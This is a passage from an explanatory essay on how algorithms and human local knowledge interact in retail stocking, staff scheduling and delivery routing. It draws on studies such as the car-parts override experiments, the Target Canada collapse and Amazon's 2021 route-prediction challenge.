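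Discretion can also spread benefits unevenly. At Gap, 77 people received the loose guarantee of 20 hours, and the share of part-timers who got it ranged from 2% to 41% between stores. The practices reduced the variability of weekly hours by 4% for staff with average service and by 6% for those with about four years, although the researchers had not asked managers to favour longer-serving staff. A manager might call this difference a fair reward for loyalty, but a newcomer who needed steady hours might disagree. The researchers found no sign that the practices made newer workers' schedules less stable, or that managers favoured men or white workers for the guarantee.

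Managers do not always know their staff well either. In *Participatory algorithmic management for worker well being*, some shift workers told researchers that their workplaces did not consistently track or use their preferences. *Rapport in Organizations* (Adhvaryu, Howell and colleagues, 2023) studied a Colombian fast-food chain as a delivery app brought sudden changes in demand. Where managers and workers were of different genders, communication was weaker and managers were less effective at moving staff where they were needed.

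Some workers prefer to take assignments from a machine. In an experiment at a Chinese warehouse, researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their orders, while others got theirs from a manager. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the first group was 15.6% to 17.9% more productive and thought the process fairer. The experiment tested the effect of workers' beliefs about the source of a task, not whether an algorithm assigns tasks better. Workers may also stop believing the algorithm is fair once they notice who keeps getting the worst jobs.

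Headquarters can also find patterns that no single manager could see. Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon (2025) examined 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains. In their article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, they report that the usual advice for reducing staff turnover, earlier notice and consistent hours, can help, but that different aspects of scheduling matter in different stores and only data can identify which ones matter at a given site. A manager who has run one shop for years may be sure that early shifts drive people away but have no way to check.

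### Working under managerial AI

Managers and workers can correct a system only if it is practical for them to disagree with it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare and five in finance. The other five worked with what the study calls managerial AI, systems whose output people had to follow unless they could justify doing otherwise. Only three of these, two crew members at a chain and a supply chain analyst, used automated scheduling. The study counted rule-based programs as AI, so its results are not specifically about language models.

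Unlike payroll records, interviews with so few people can show how a workplace makes it hard for workers to object. The interviews cannot establish how common this is or whether the systems' decisions were bad. The workers compared the present with their memories of an earlier arrangement, and the researchers did not interview the executives who chose the systems.

Across the five cases, people needed a reason to depart from the system but little explanation for following it. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This puts local knowledge, especially tacit knowledge, at a disadvantage even when overriding the system is technically easy.

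The crew usually followed the system, but not always. One crew member said that when someone came to check, they followed it for a while and then went back to doing what they wanted. He said they didn't really like the system, which could mean that it assigned people badly or only that it gave them jobs they disliked. If the crew changes stations without telling anyone, nobody learns whether the assignments were wrong.

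The same man wondered why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the system was rewarding speed, but had no way to find out. He also had much less contact with managers and other workers, and missed it. Lee and colleagues argue that people had used such conversations to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn the job. Workers could also easily mention a delivery that always came late.

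The supply chain analyst complained about colleagues who ignored the system's output and did things their own way, because this "breaks everything for everyone else". He could see how one person's change disrupted later work, while the crew members mostly saw their own stations.

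## Automatic stock ordering and the managers who override it

Many retailers let a program reorder stock. It counts stock as it comes in and goes out, and orders more from the supplier when the count gets low, usually without anyone checking the shelf. Store staff can see when the count is wrong, and buyers hear things from suppliers that never reach the program. But the same people also override good decisions, and a field experiment has measured how much that costs.

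### How a wrong record empties a shelf

Automatic replenishment depends on four numbers. The stock record is the quantity of a product that the computer shows for a store. The forecast is how much the store expects to sell. The reorder point is the level at which the program orders more, and the order quantity is how much it then buys. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, describe a common version with a fixed order quantity. The program updates the record each day:

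new record = old record + deliveries − scanned sales

It places an order when the record, plus anything already on its way, is at or below the reorder point:

reorder point = forecast sales during the delivery time + safety stock

Safety stock is a reserve for days when customers buy more than expected. In Kang and Gershwin's example, a shop sells about ten units a day, deliveries take three days and each order is for 50 units. A safety stock of 11 gives a reorder point of 30 + 11 = 41.

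When someone steals a unit or throws away a broken one without reporting it, the unit stays on the record, which is then one too high. The table shows the effect as these errors add up in a shop that sells exactly ten units a day.

| Units in the record but not in the shop | Units on the shelf when the record reaches 41 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | The order arrives with 11 units left |
| 11 | 30 | The shelf empties just as the order arrives |
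| 21 | 20 | The shelf is empty one day in every six |
| 41 | 0 | The shelf is empty three days in every eight |
| 42 | The record never reaches 41 | The shelf stays empty and the program never orders again |

In the last row, the shelf is empty and the record is stuck at 42, because only a sale could lower it and there is nothing left to sell. Researchers call this inventory freezing. If a clerk notices and orders 50 units by hand, the shop gets five days of sales before the shelf is empty again and the record is back at 42. Setting the record to zero fixes the problem.

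Kang and Gershwin simulated a year in which nobody corrected the stock record. When one unit vanished for every 100 that customers wanted, the shop lost 17% of its potential sales to empty shelves. When 2.4 vanished, it lost more than half. Faster deliveries increased the losses, because a shop that can restock quickly keeps less safety stock. These figures assume that nobody intervenes, but in a real shop somebody may notice the empty shelf long before the year ends.

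A frozen product can be spotted in the data because something that normally sells ten a day suddenly sells none. Kang and Gershwin suggest resetting the stock record to zero whenever that happens. In their model, the chance of a day without any demand is less than one in a million, so the rule would rarely reset a correct record. The rule would be useless for a car part that a store sells once a year. An AI agent ordering from the same records would have the same difficulty, unless it could have someone check the shelf.

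### How many records are wrong

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors and differences between stores for only 2.7%, so a few careless stores cannot explain the problem.

A record counts as wrong even if it is off by one unit, and many errors are small. At a different retailer, which Kang and Gershwin call Company A, 51% of records matched the stock exactly and 76% were within five units. In the example above, an error of five units would use up less than half the safety stock.

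Stock records become inaccurate for ordinary reasons. A cashier rewarded for speed may scan one of two similar products twice because they cost the same, so one record falls by two and the other doesn't change. A customer may leave a jar in the wrong aisle. Correcting the records can also introduce errors. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1960 study that traced about 80% of the discrepancies at a US government supply facility to the correction procedures themselves.

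Rekik and colleagues found that about 65% of products in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain had wrong stock records, typically off by three or four units. They estimate that a full stock count raised a store's sales by about 11% over the next two months, and that the whole gain came from products whose records had been too high, which is what the freezing mechanism would predict. The size of the gain is less certain, because the estimate is based on a comparison of two city-centre shops, and any other change at either shop could have affected it. In an earlier simulation, DeHoratius and Raman estimated that frozen products reduced sales by about 1%, which they considered a minimum.

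### Target in Canada

The American discount chain Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and had closed all 133 by April 2015. About 17,600 people lost their jobs. A year after Target's Canadian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, the magazine Canadian Business interviewed close to 30 former employees, who spoke anonymously. Target declined to comment on specific issues, so most of the detail comes from the former employees.

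Target had paid $1.8 billion in 2011 for the leases of Zellers, a Canadian chain, and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. Adapting its American software to handle Canadian dollars and French characters would have taken too long, so Target bought a system from the German company SAP. The system stored the details of every product and sent them to other programs that forecast demand, reordered stock and ran the warehouses.

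Staff had to enter data for about 75,000 products. Much of the work fell to young assistants straight out of school, who got the details from suppliers and had too little experience to challenge them. Some dimensions went in as inches instead of centimetres, or in the wrong order. Some prices were in the wrong currency. An internal team estimated that the information was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States.

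In the autumn of 2012, the company stopped its other merchandising work so that staff could check every entry with the suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries. The check, known as "data week", took two weeks and removed the worst errors.

The remaining errors still held up goods. If someone entered an order of 1,000 toothbrushes as ten boxes of 100 and the supplier sent four boxes of 250, the warehouse software couldn't match the shipment to the order, and workers had to set the boxes aside. Buyers had also ordered far too much stock. The forecasting program needed years of sales history, which a new chain doesn't have, so they used optimistic projections from American headquarters. Some also relied on suppliers, who told them that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers had. By the autumn of 2013 the three warehouses were overflowing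 and loaded trailers waited in the yards, while shoppers complained about empty shelves.

Head office often learned about those shelves when somebody from store operations phoned, confused and angry, to ask where a product was. Until then, the software at head office showed the product as in stock.

Employees found ways around the system. When a crate that should have held a dozen boxes of paper towels held only ten, warehouse workers sometimes cut it open, added two and taped it shut. That got the crate to a store, but if the product entry was wrong, the same error would stop the next crate too. In the stores, the program that told staff when to refill a shelf needed the exact dimensions of every product and shelf. Its calculations were unreliable, and Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, switched it off when the first three stores opened. Employees walked the aisles to check the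 shelves instead, which was slow, and they made mistakes.

Target judged its head-office analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure brought a call from a vice-president. Some analysts found that if they turned off automatic replenishment for a product, the system stopped reporting it as missing. Their figures improved, but stores went without the products. Two people involved in uncovering this said that some of the switching off may have been human error. When Fisher's successor ordered the function turned back on in 2014, the company saw for the first time how few of its products were actually in stock.

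That year Target also installed a check that rejected faulty entries, such as a product code with a digit missing. Its American system had always had such checks. By the end of 2014 the shelves were much fuller, but when the new chief executive toured stores in January 2015, he was bothered by the lack of customers. Bad data had driven shoppers away, but it was only one cause of the collapse. Fortune (2015) also cited high prices and the dismal locations of the old Zellers stores. As in Louisville, senior staff had raised the problems before opening day, but nobody at the decisive meeting in February 2013 openly asked for a delay.

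### Overriding the decision: the 2020 experiment

Target's analysts switched off reordering to protect their own figures. Merchants at an American car-parts retailer, the head-office buyers who decide what its stores carry, had a better reason to override a program, because they might have had information it lacked. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured whether their overrides increased profit.

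The retailer had built a tool that flagged weak products for removal from particular stores, to free up shelf space. It drew on local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept those parts in the stores, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

For 12 months, the retailer ignored these overrides in some stores and honoured them in the rest. The researchers drew the stores at random, separately for each part, so that each part followed the tool in about 15% of stores and the merchants in about 85%. The design covered 4,397 parts and 2,815 stores, though the university's account gives more than 30,000 products. Comparing each part with itself across stores prevents bias from merchants having overridden the tool for unusually good or bad parts.

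Honouring the overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, those new to the market. Profitability fell overall because the great majority of parts were mature or declining. If new parts had brought in 5% of the profit, for example, a fall of about 7.3% on everything else would have produced the overall figure.

The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants can ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see which parts are failing before independent shops do. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time. The experiment did not measure those conversations, but a statistical test can check whether overrides contain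 information that a program lacks.

The merchants had private information, but it was hardly local knowledge. They worked at head office and dealt with stores all over the country. The tool had registrations and weather data, which gave it more information about any one town than they had.

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, summarises a separate study at a car-parts retailer, which may be the same company. This study found more needless overrides. For one product category, managers overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations, and nearly four in five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation that they might have improved. Their judgement was worth more for new parts and for parts with volatile demand.

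Some of the mistakes came from pressure by store owners. Many of the stores were independent, and their owners were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. These overrides followed the owners' preferences and made the stocking decisions worse, even though an owner may well know the town better than the model does.

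### Adjusting the forecast: the 2025 experiment

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different arrangement at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the sales forecast for a part before an inventory algorithm used it. For a comparison group of parts, the algorithm used its own forecast. Letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

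The experiment covered 17,476 parts, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers, according to the *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*. Only 521 of the parts, about 3%, were in their growth stage. The merchants altered the forecast for about four in five of the established parts, so their changes were not limited to special cases.

Nearly all the benefit came from the parts that had earned the most gross margin (units sold times margin per unit) in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the total benefit and the top fifth for 97%. In the next fifth, the merchants' changes reduced profit. By these figures, letting merchants adjust only the top 30% of parts would have produced about 7% more benefit than letting them adjust everything, and would have saved them most of the work. The benefit was also far larger for new parts than for established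 ones, and larger for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones.

Kesavan and colleagues also show why a person with real information can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes (η) add variance, Var(η). They help only if they offset the algorithm's errors (ε) strongly enough that Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η).

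Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by ten units, half the time too high and half the time too low, and a merchant adjusts every forecast by ten. Adjusting in the right direction removes the error, while adjusting in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. Forecasters usually judge accuracy by the average squared error, which counts an error of 20 as heavily as four errors of ten. On this measure, the merchant must be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the algorithm. A merchant who is right 70% of the time clearly knows something, but still raises the average squared error from 100 to 120.

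The merchants in the experiment passed this test. Their changes had a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065.

For parts from large suppliers, the adjustments made no measurable difference to forecast accuracy, yet they raised profit more than they did for parts from small suppliers. Running out of a profitable part costs more than keeping one too many of a cheap one, so adjustments can lead to better orders without making forecasts more accurate on average.

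### Should people correct the inputs and leave the outputs alone?

Together, the two experiments suggest that correcting an algorithm's inputs works better than overriding its decisions. Profit fell when merchants overrode the tool's decision and rose when they corrected a number that went into the algorithm. The frozen shelf seems to support this too, because ordering by hand helps for five days, while correcting the record has a lasting effect.

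But the experiments differed in more than this.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | Whether to keep a part that the tool would remove | The forecast that the algorithm used |
| Parts involved | Parts flagged as weak | A broad range, 97% of them established |
| Average effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New parts | Gain of more than 23% | Much larger gain than for established parts |
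| Older parts | Loss | Gain for high earners, no clear effect for low earners |

In 2020 the merchants saw a list of parts with poor prospects and could only say yes or no. Every override kept a part that the tool expected to do badly, so a merchant who disliked dropping products would have repeated the same mistake. In 2025 the merchants could choose how large a change to make. The algorithm still worked out what each store should stock, so they did not have to judge individual stores.

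Both experiments probably involved the same retailer. Two of the researchers worked on both, and in 2021 George Mason University reported that they were planning more experiments with the company from the first. The published abstracts do not name the retailer. If it was the same company, its merchants may have learned from the earlier result, and its software may have changed between the experiments. A proper test of the rule would need to randomly assign some merchants to correct inputs and others to correct outputs for the same parts, and neither experiment did this.

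The rule also fails within each experiment. Overriding the output was very profitable for new parts in 2020, and adjusting the input lost money on some low earners in 2025. At Target Canada, the warehouses filled up because people had supplied optimistic sales projections as inputs.

Overriding outputs also has a theoretical case. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a person who sets a limit on what an algorithm may decide. In their example, a pricing program would charge $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, but the station manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station round the corner charges $4.80. They show that such a limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow. It can help, even with plenty of data, if the algorithm lacks information about the market, uses the wrong model or learns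 from contaminated data.

Target Canada had a lot of bad data. To correct an input, someone has to find out which of the 50 to 80 fields is wrong. A store manager can reject a proposed order for 4,000 snow shovels in May without knowing which field caused it. Correcting the input is better when someone can trace the error, because otherwise the error will recur with the next order. A limit on outputs is useful for errors that nobody has traced yet.

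Human judgement helped with new parts in both experiments, whichever number the merchants were allowed to change. This suggests that what the merchants knew mattered more than which number they changed. It remains unclear how a company can use that knowledge without also adopting the merchants' mistakes.

### Asking only for what the program lacks

Companies usually ask people for their own forecasts. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose instead asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that they have and the algorithm doesn't use. The researchers call the answer a private information adjustment.

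Imagine that a program forecasts sales of 100 brake sensors from past sales and car registrations. A merchant has heard from a supplier that the sensors are failing early, which should add 20. If the company asks for her own forecast, she has to repeat the program's work in her head, where she might arrive at 85 on one day and 110 on another, and then add the 20. If it asks only for the adjustment, she can answer 20. In simplified form:

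her own forecast = public part + error in the public part + private part + error in the private part

her adjustment = private part + error in the private part

Asking the second question avoids the mistakes she would make with data that the program handles better. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove in their model that it produces more accurate forecasts when people make random errors, but has no advantage when they are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with people's errors in using the public data and shrinks with their errors in using what only they know. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results, though neither group had the informal knowledge of suppliers that a manager builds up over a career. The method also works only for knowledge that people can express as a number.

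In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) gave online participants an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and let them change the predictions as they chose. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and the weights changed little from one prediction to the next.

Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, a shop manager guesses 140, and she always splits the difference, so she orders 120. If her guess is higher only because she misjudged the sales history, she trusted the algorithm too little and should have ordered 100. If it is higher because she knows about an upcoming festival, and the festival does add 40 sales, she trusted the algorithm too much and should have ordered 140. In the experiment, always splitting the difference raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

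Telling participants which information the algorithm used, without explaining how, cut their error by 25%. A further intervention, which encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, cut error by 34%. A shop might apply the first, simpler remedy by noting beside each forecast that it includes last year's sales and the weather but no local events.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping evidence as independent. A manager who has noticed falling sales and then sees a low forecast based on those same sales may feel she has two reasons to cut the order when she has only one. Overconfidence is another problem. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to AI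 predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

Managers with experience of the job may still have these habits. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment with store managers, found that they delayed orders the algorithm recommended, rushed to place others it did not, and tended to inflate quantities. They departed from the algorithm more when it was more accurate. The researchers suggest that managers trust their own judgment on easy products, where the algorithm also does well, and rely on the algorithm for hard ones. The car-parts managers in FM magazine's account showed the opposite tendency. Their odds of overriding the system were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which is a difference in the right direction but a small one, given that they overrode the system nearly half the time.

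## Amazon's attempt to learn routes from its drivers

Amazon's software gives delivery drivers an order of stops, which they often change on the road, much as the merchants changed stock orders. The company has a record of the routes they drove. In 2021 it published thousands of these routes and offered prizes for software that could predict the order good drivers would choose for a new set of stops. If such software worked, a company could collect local knowledge without anyone having to put it into words.

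### Why drivers leave the computed route

Finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops is called the travelling salesman problem. Computers can solve it exactly for a van with 150 stops, so a driver is unlikely to find a shorter route. But drivers know which roads are hard to navigate in traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together. Route-planning models usually leave out this knowledge, according to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*.

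A van might have four parcels for one wide street, one for each side of the road in both the near block and the far block. The near block is five minutes from the depot, and the far block is three minutes further on. Getting to the other side of the road takes two minutes.

| Order of stops | Driving time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Near left, far left, far right, near right | 5 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 18 |
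| Near left, near right, far right, far left | 5 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 20 |

A program that counts only driving time picks the first route. A driver may prefer the second because it finishes each block in one visit. If the driver can park once per block and carry both parcels to the doors, this may save more than the two minutes of driving that the second route adds.

### The 2021 challenge

Amazon ran the contest with the Center for Transportation and Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The contest data cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers drove in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*). Entrants received 6,112 of these routes, including the order in which the driver made the stops. Amazon kept the other 3,072 hidden for the final test.

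An average route in the training set had 148 stops and about 240 parcels, and took eight hours. The data included the travel time between every pair of stops, the size of each parcel, any delivery window the customer had chosen, and each stop's zone, a small planning area that Amazon had drawn. The company rated each route high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. All the hidden routes had the high rating.

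The score measured how much a predicted route differed from the one the driver took:

score = SD × ERP_norm / ERP_e

SD, the sequence deviation, measures how far the stops are out of order. ERP_norm adds up the changes needed to turn one order into the other, giving more weight to changes between distant stops than between neighbours. ERP_e is the number of those changes. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a random order scores about 0.915. The score measures resemblance to the driver's route, so a program could not improve its score by finding a faster or safer one.

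More than 2,000 people in 229 teams took part, and 45 entries reached the final judging. Many used neural networks, but the winners did not.

### How the winning method works

Three professors won the $100,000 first prize and described an improved version of their program in a later paper, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022). They first compared the drivers' routes with the shortest possible ones, using 1,107 of the released routes that had the high rating and no failed deliveries. The drivers' routes averaged 204 minutes of travel, while the shortest averaged 181. The drivers therefore seemed to be following rules that travel time did not capture, and the team set out to identify those rules.

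The most obvious rule was that drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next. A route has about 20 zones with seven stops each. To make a program follow this rule, one can add a large number to the travel time of every trip between zones. In the example of the wide street, each block can be a zone, the depot another, and the added time 100 minutes. The 18-minute route makes four trips between zones, which brings its total to 418 minutes. The program therefore chooses the 20-minute route, which makes three and totals 320.

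To order the zones in a new route, the program looks for a past route from the same depot that shares many of them, favoring highly rated routes. If the earlier driver visited zone A before zone B, the new route should generally do the same.

More rules came from the zones' labels. On one route, the driver visited ten zones in this order:

| Last letter of the label | Zones in the order visited |
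|---|---|
| E | A-2.2E, A-2.1E |
| D | A-2.1D, A-2.2D, A-2.3D |
| C | A-2.3C, A-2.2C, A-2.1C |
| B | A-2.1B, A-2.2B |

The driver finished all the zones with one letter before moving on to the next. The number before the letter fell, rose, fell and rose again. The program looks for similar patterns in the labels of a new route and turns them into constraints.

It then searches for a short route that obeys the constraints. Starting from a roughly random order, it cuts three or four links between stops and rejoins the pieces differently. It keeps the new route only if that route is shorter and its penalty for broken constraints is no higher. The penalty test rejects more than 90% of the changes that would shorten the route. When the program finds no more improvements, it alters the best route so far and searches again.

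The scores on the 1,107 routes show what each set of rules contributed.

| What the program follows | Score |
|---|---|
| Shortest route, with no other rules | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Also use the zone order of a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also group zones with similar labels | 0.027 |
| Also go back and forth within the groups | 0.020 |
| Follow the driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

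The last row is a benchmark that no contest entry could use, because the driver has not yet chosen an order when a program plans a new route. On the hidden routes, the version that won the contest scored 0.0248. The second and third teams, which also grouped stops by zone, scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The contest allowed 12 hours for learning from the past routes, and the winning program took 109 seconds.

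### Whose pattern did the program learn?

*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (Mesa, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) compares an Amazon route with 177 minutes of travel to a solver's route with 172. Both routes finish each zone before starting the next, so they differ only in the order of stops and zones. The paper describes the 177-minute route as performed by a driver in the text, but as planned by Amazon in the caption.

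The main difficulty with the contest is that the habits seen in the drivers' routes could have come from the drivers or from Amazon's software. The drivers started from a route Amazon had computed and adjusted it, and Amazon did not release the computed routes. If the software already finishes each zone and goes back and forth between zones, a program that learned these habits from the data may only have reproduced what the software does.

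Cook and colleagues think the large-scale pattern probably comes from Amazon's algorithms and the small adjustments from the drivers, but they say nobody can measure how much each contributed without the computed routes. With those routes, Amazon could score its plans against the routes the drivers took. If the plans scored about 0.02, copying them would be enough to explain the winners' success. If they scored 0.06, the drivers must have changed a great deal, and the program must have learned some of those changes.

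Even without this test, there are reasons to doubt that the programs learned much about parking or awkward turns. Following the driver's zone order reduces the score from 0.070 to 0.005, so only a small part of the error comes from the order of stops within a zone, where a driver's knowledge of a particular street would mostly show. The scoring rule also gives little weight to the order of neighbouring stops, so a program could win without learning that order.

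The data were also too sparse for learning this kind of knowledge. Few stops or streets appeared more than once, which made it hard for Cook and colleagues to find rules about particular places, and Amazon had altered the locations to protect privacy. A program could learn from such data that drivers like to finish a zone, but it could hardly learn that vans should avoid a certain street at half past three. A company with years of exact records for the same streets could learn more.

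The large-scale pattern may still partly reflect the drivers' judgment. They were free to depart from the plan, so they may have kept parts of it because they approved of them. But they may also have kept those parts out of habit, or because the warehouse had loaded the parcels in that order.

Copying drivers also means copying their mistakes. On the 1,107 routes, the drivers' order of stops missed 647 delivery windows out of about 163,000 stops. When Cook and colleagues made their full set of rules respect the windows, the prediction score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215. A delivery company would presumably want parcels to arrive on time, even if this made its routes less like the drivers'. Mesa and colleagues therefore suggest showing planners several routes that balance travel time and similarity to past routes in different ways. For the 177-minute route, one such compromise took 174.5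 minutes.

### Working backwards from decisions to rules

The winning program's rules came from people who studied the routes and noticed patterns. In August 2026, Holani, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Carnegie Mellon University published a more systematic method in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision* and tried it on the same data. They use inverse optimisation, which starts with decisions somebody has made and looks for the costs that would make them the best choice, or close to it, whereas ordinary optimisation starts with the costs and finds the best decision.

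In their model, the cost of driving from zone *i* to zone *j* is:

cost(i, j) = θ(i, j) − Σ P(k) × M(i, j, k), summed over every rule k

Here θ is a base cost, which starts as the distance between the zones. M is 1 if the trip follows rule *k*, such as "stay among zones with the same letter", and 0 if it doesn't. P is the reward for following that rule, which the method has to learn. Suppose a driver could go to a zone 3 km away but chooses one 4 km away that has the same letter as the current zone. A reward of at least 1 km for staying with the same letter can explain that choice.

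Real routes involve many such choices, so the method compares whole routes. It guesses the rewards, finds the route that scores best under that guess and checks whether it scores higher than the one the driver took. If so, the guess is at least partly wrong, and the method adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference between the two scores. It repeats this until it finds no route that scores higher than the driver's or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

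The two rules that best fitted the data closely match the groups Cook and colleagues had used. One keeps the van among zones whose labels differ only in the number before the last letter. The other keeps it within the larger area that contains those zones. A third level of grouping did not help. With distance alone, the model scored 0.0632 on the test routes. Adding the two rules lowered the score to 0.0573, and adjusting the base costs as well lowered it to 0.0533.

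This is a much worse score than the 0.0248 that won in 2021, but people can read the model's rules. A depot manager could look through the weighted rules, recognise one as a leftover from an old warehouse layout and delete it. The rules also show how simpler models go wrong. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger areas 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did.

However, Holani and colleagues treat the pattern as the drivers' own and do not discuss the routes that Amazon had computed for them. Their method can work well when it is clear who made the decisions. In a test with artificial data, it correctly found that an invented production planner never made more than five products at one plant. The Amazon routes may reflect decisions by both the software and the driver, and the method would find one set of rules for both.

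The analysis can also find only rules that someone has listed as candidates. All the candidates for Amazon were ways of grouping the company's own zone labels, so the analysis could not have found a rule about parking, however carefully the drivers had followed it.

### Is local knowledge just data that nobody has recorded?

If software could learn what drivers know by studying the routes they take, that would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that control will move to headquarters. They argue that AI makes existing records easier to use, learns skills from recordings of people at work and finds patterns that no person could. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now find out from detailed sales data.

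Their argument rests on a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers. People in the model put more effort into a business when they own the equipment, because they can then claim more of the proceeds. If a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, it is best for her to own the equipment that depends on it. If AI can copy the knowledge to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better when:

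λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could achieve without headquarters. If she could achieve a fifth of it alone, central ownership wins whenever coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%. It may also win at lower values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

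One of their examples dates from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

The Amazon contest only partly supports the central claim that drivers' knowledge can be copied. Programs recovered a regular pattern from records of past routes quickly and with few resources, but headquarters may already have known that pattern. The contest did not show that programs could recover facts known only to the drivers.

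One objection, raised by the economist Acemoglu (2023) in a column that Addis Fortune (2026) later reprinted, is that conditions change. He reads Hayek as concerned mainly with how people adapt to change, and with how they create information as well as use it. On this reading, even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed knowledge, because some of it does not exist until somebody responds to a new situation. The contest data were already three years old when Amazon released them. With live tracking, the next driver could learn of a detour around a burst water main within minutes, but the first driver would still have to decide what to do.

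Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, in rare situations with little past data, and where people have to read signals on the spot, such as a customer's expression. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

Another objection is that records show what people did but not why. Holani and colleagues note that analysts usually have only the final decisions to work from. Suppose the drivers at one depot avoid a certain street every afternoon. The reason could be school traffic, in which case they should use the street again in the summer holidays, or a low bridge, in which case they should always avoid it in a tall van. A program given only term-time routes in tall vans cannot determine which reason applies. More varied data would help, as would asking a driver who knows the reason and is willing to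 give it.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb accepts that AI can move knowledge but doubts that the knowledge will always move towards the centre. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while a franchise's manual already records many of its local routines. AI could therefore give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain.

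Cook and colleagues found that their program could produce a good route in under a second on a laptop, and they consider it fast enough for a delivery driver's handheld device. A driver who knows that a street is blocked could skip it and have the device rearrange the remaining stops.

### Why workers might keep what they know to themselves

A company can record where a van goes without the driver's help, but it needs the driver's cooperation to learn why the van goes there. Louisville's bus drivers offered their reasons freely, but officials did not act on them. Workers may share less if they expect a machine to take over what they know.

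Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested this with 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a realistic case from their own field, such as an employee's confidential complaint about a manager, explaining their reasoning and answering questions from simulated colleagues. A language model condensed what they said into a reusable guide. The researchers then asked for permission to share the material within an organisation, telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that other professionals would use it and the rest that AI systems would.

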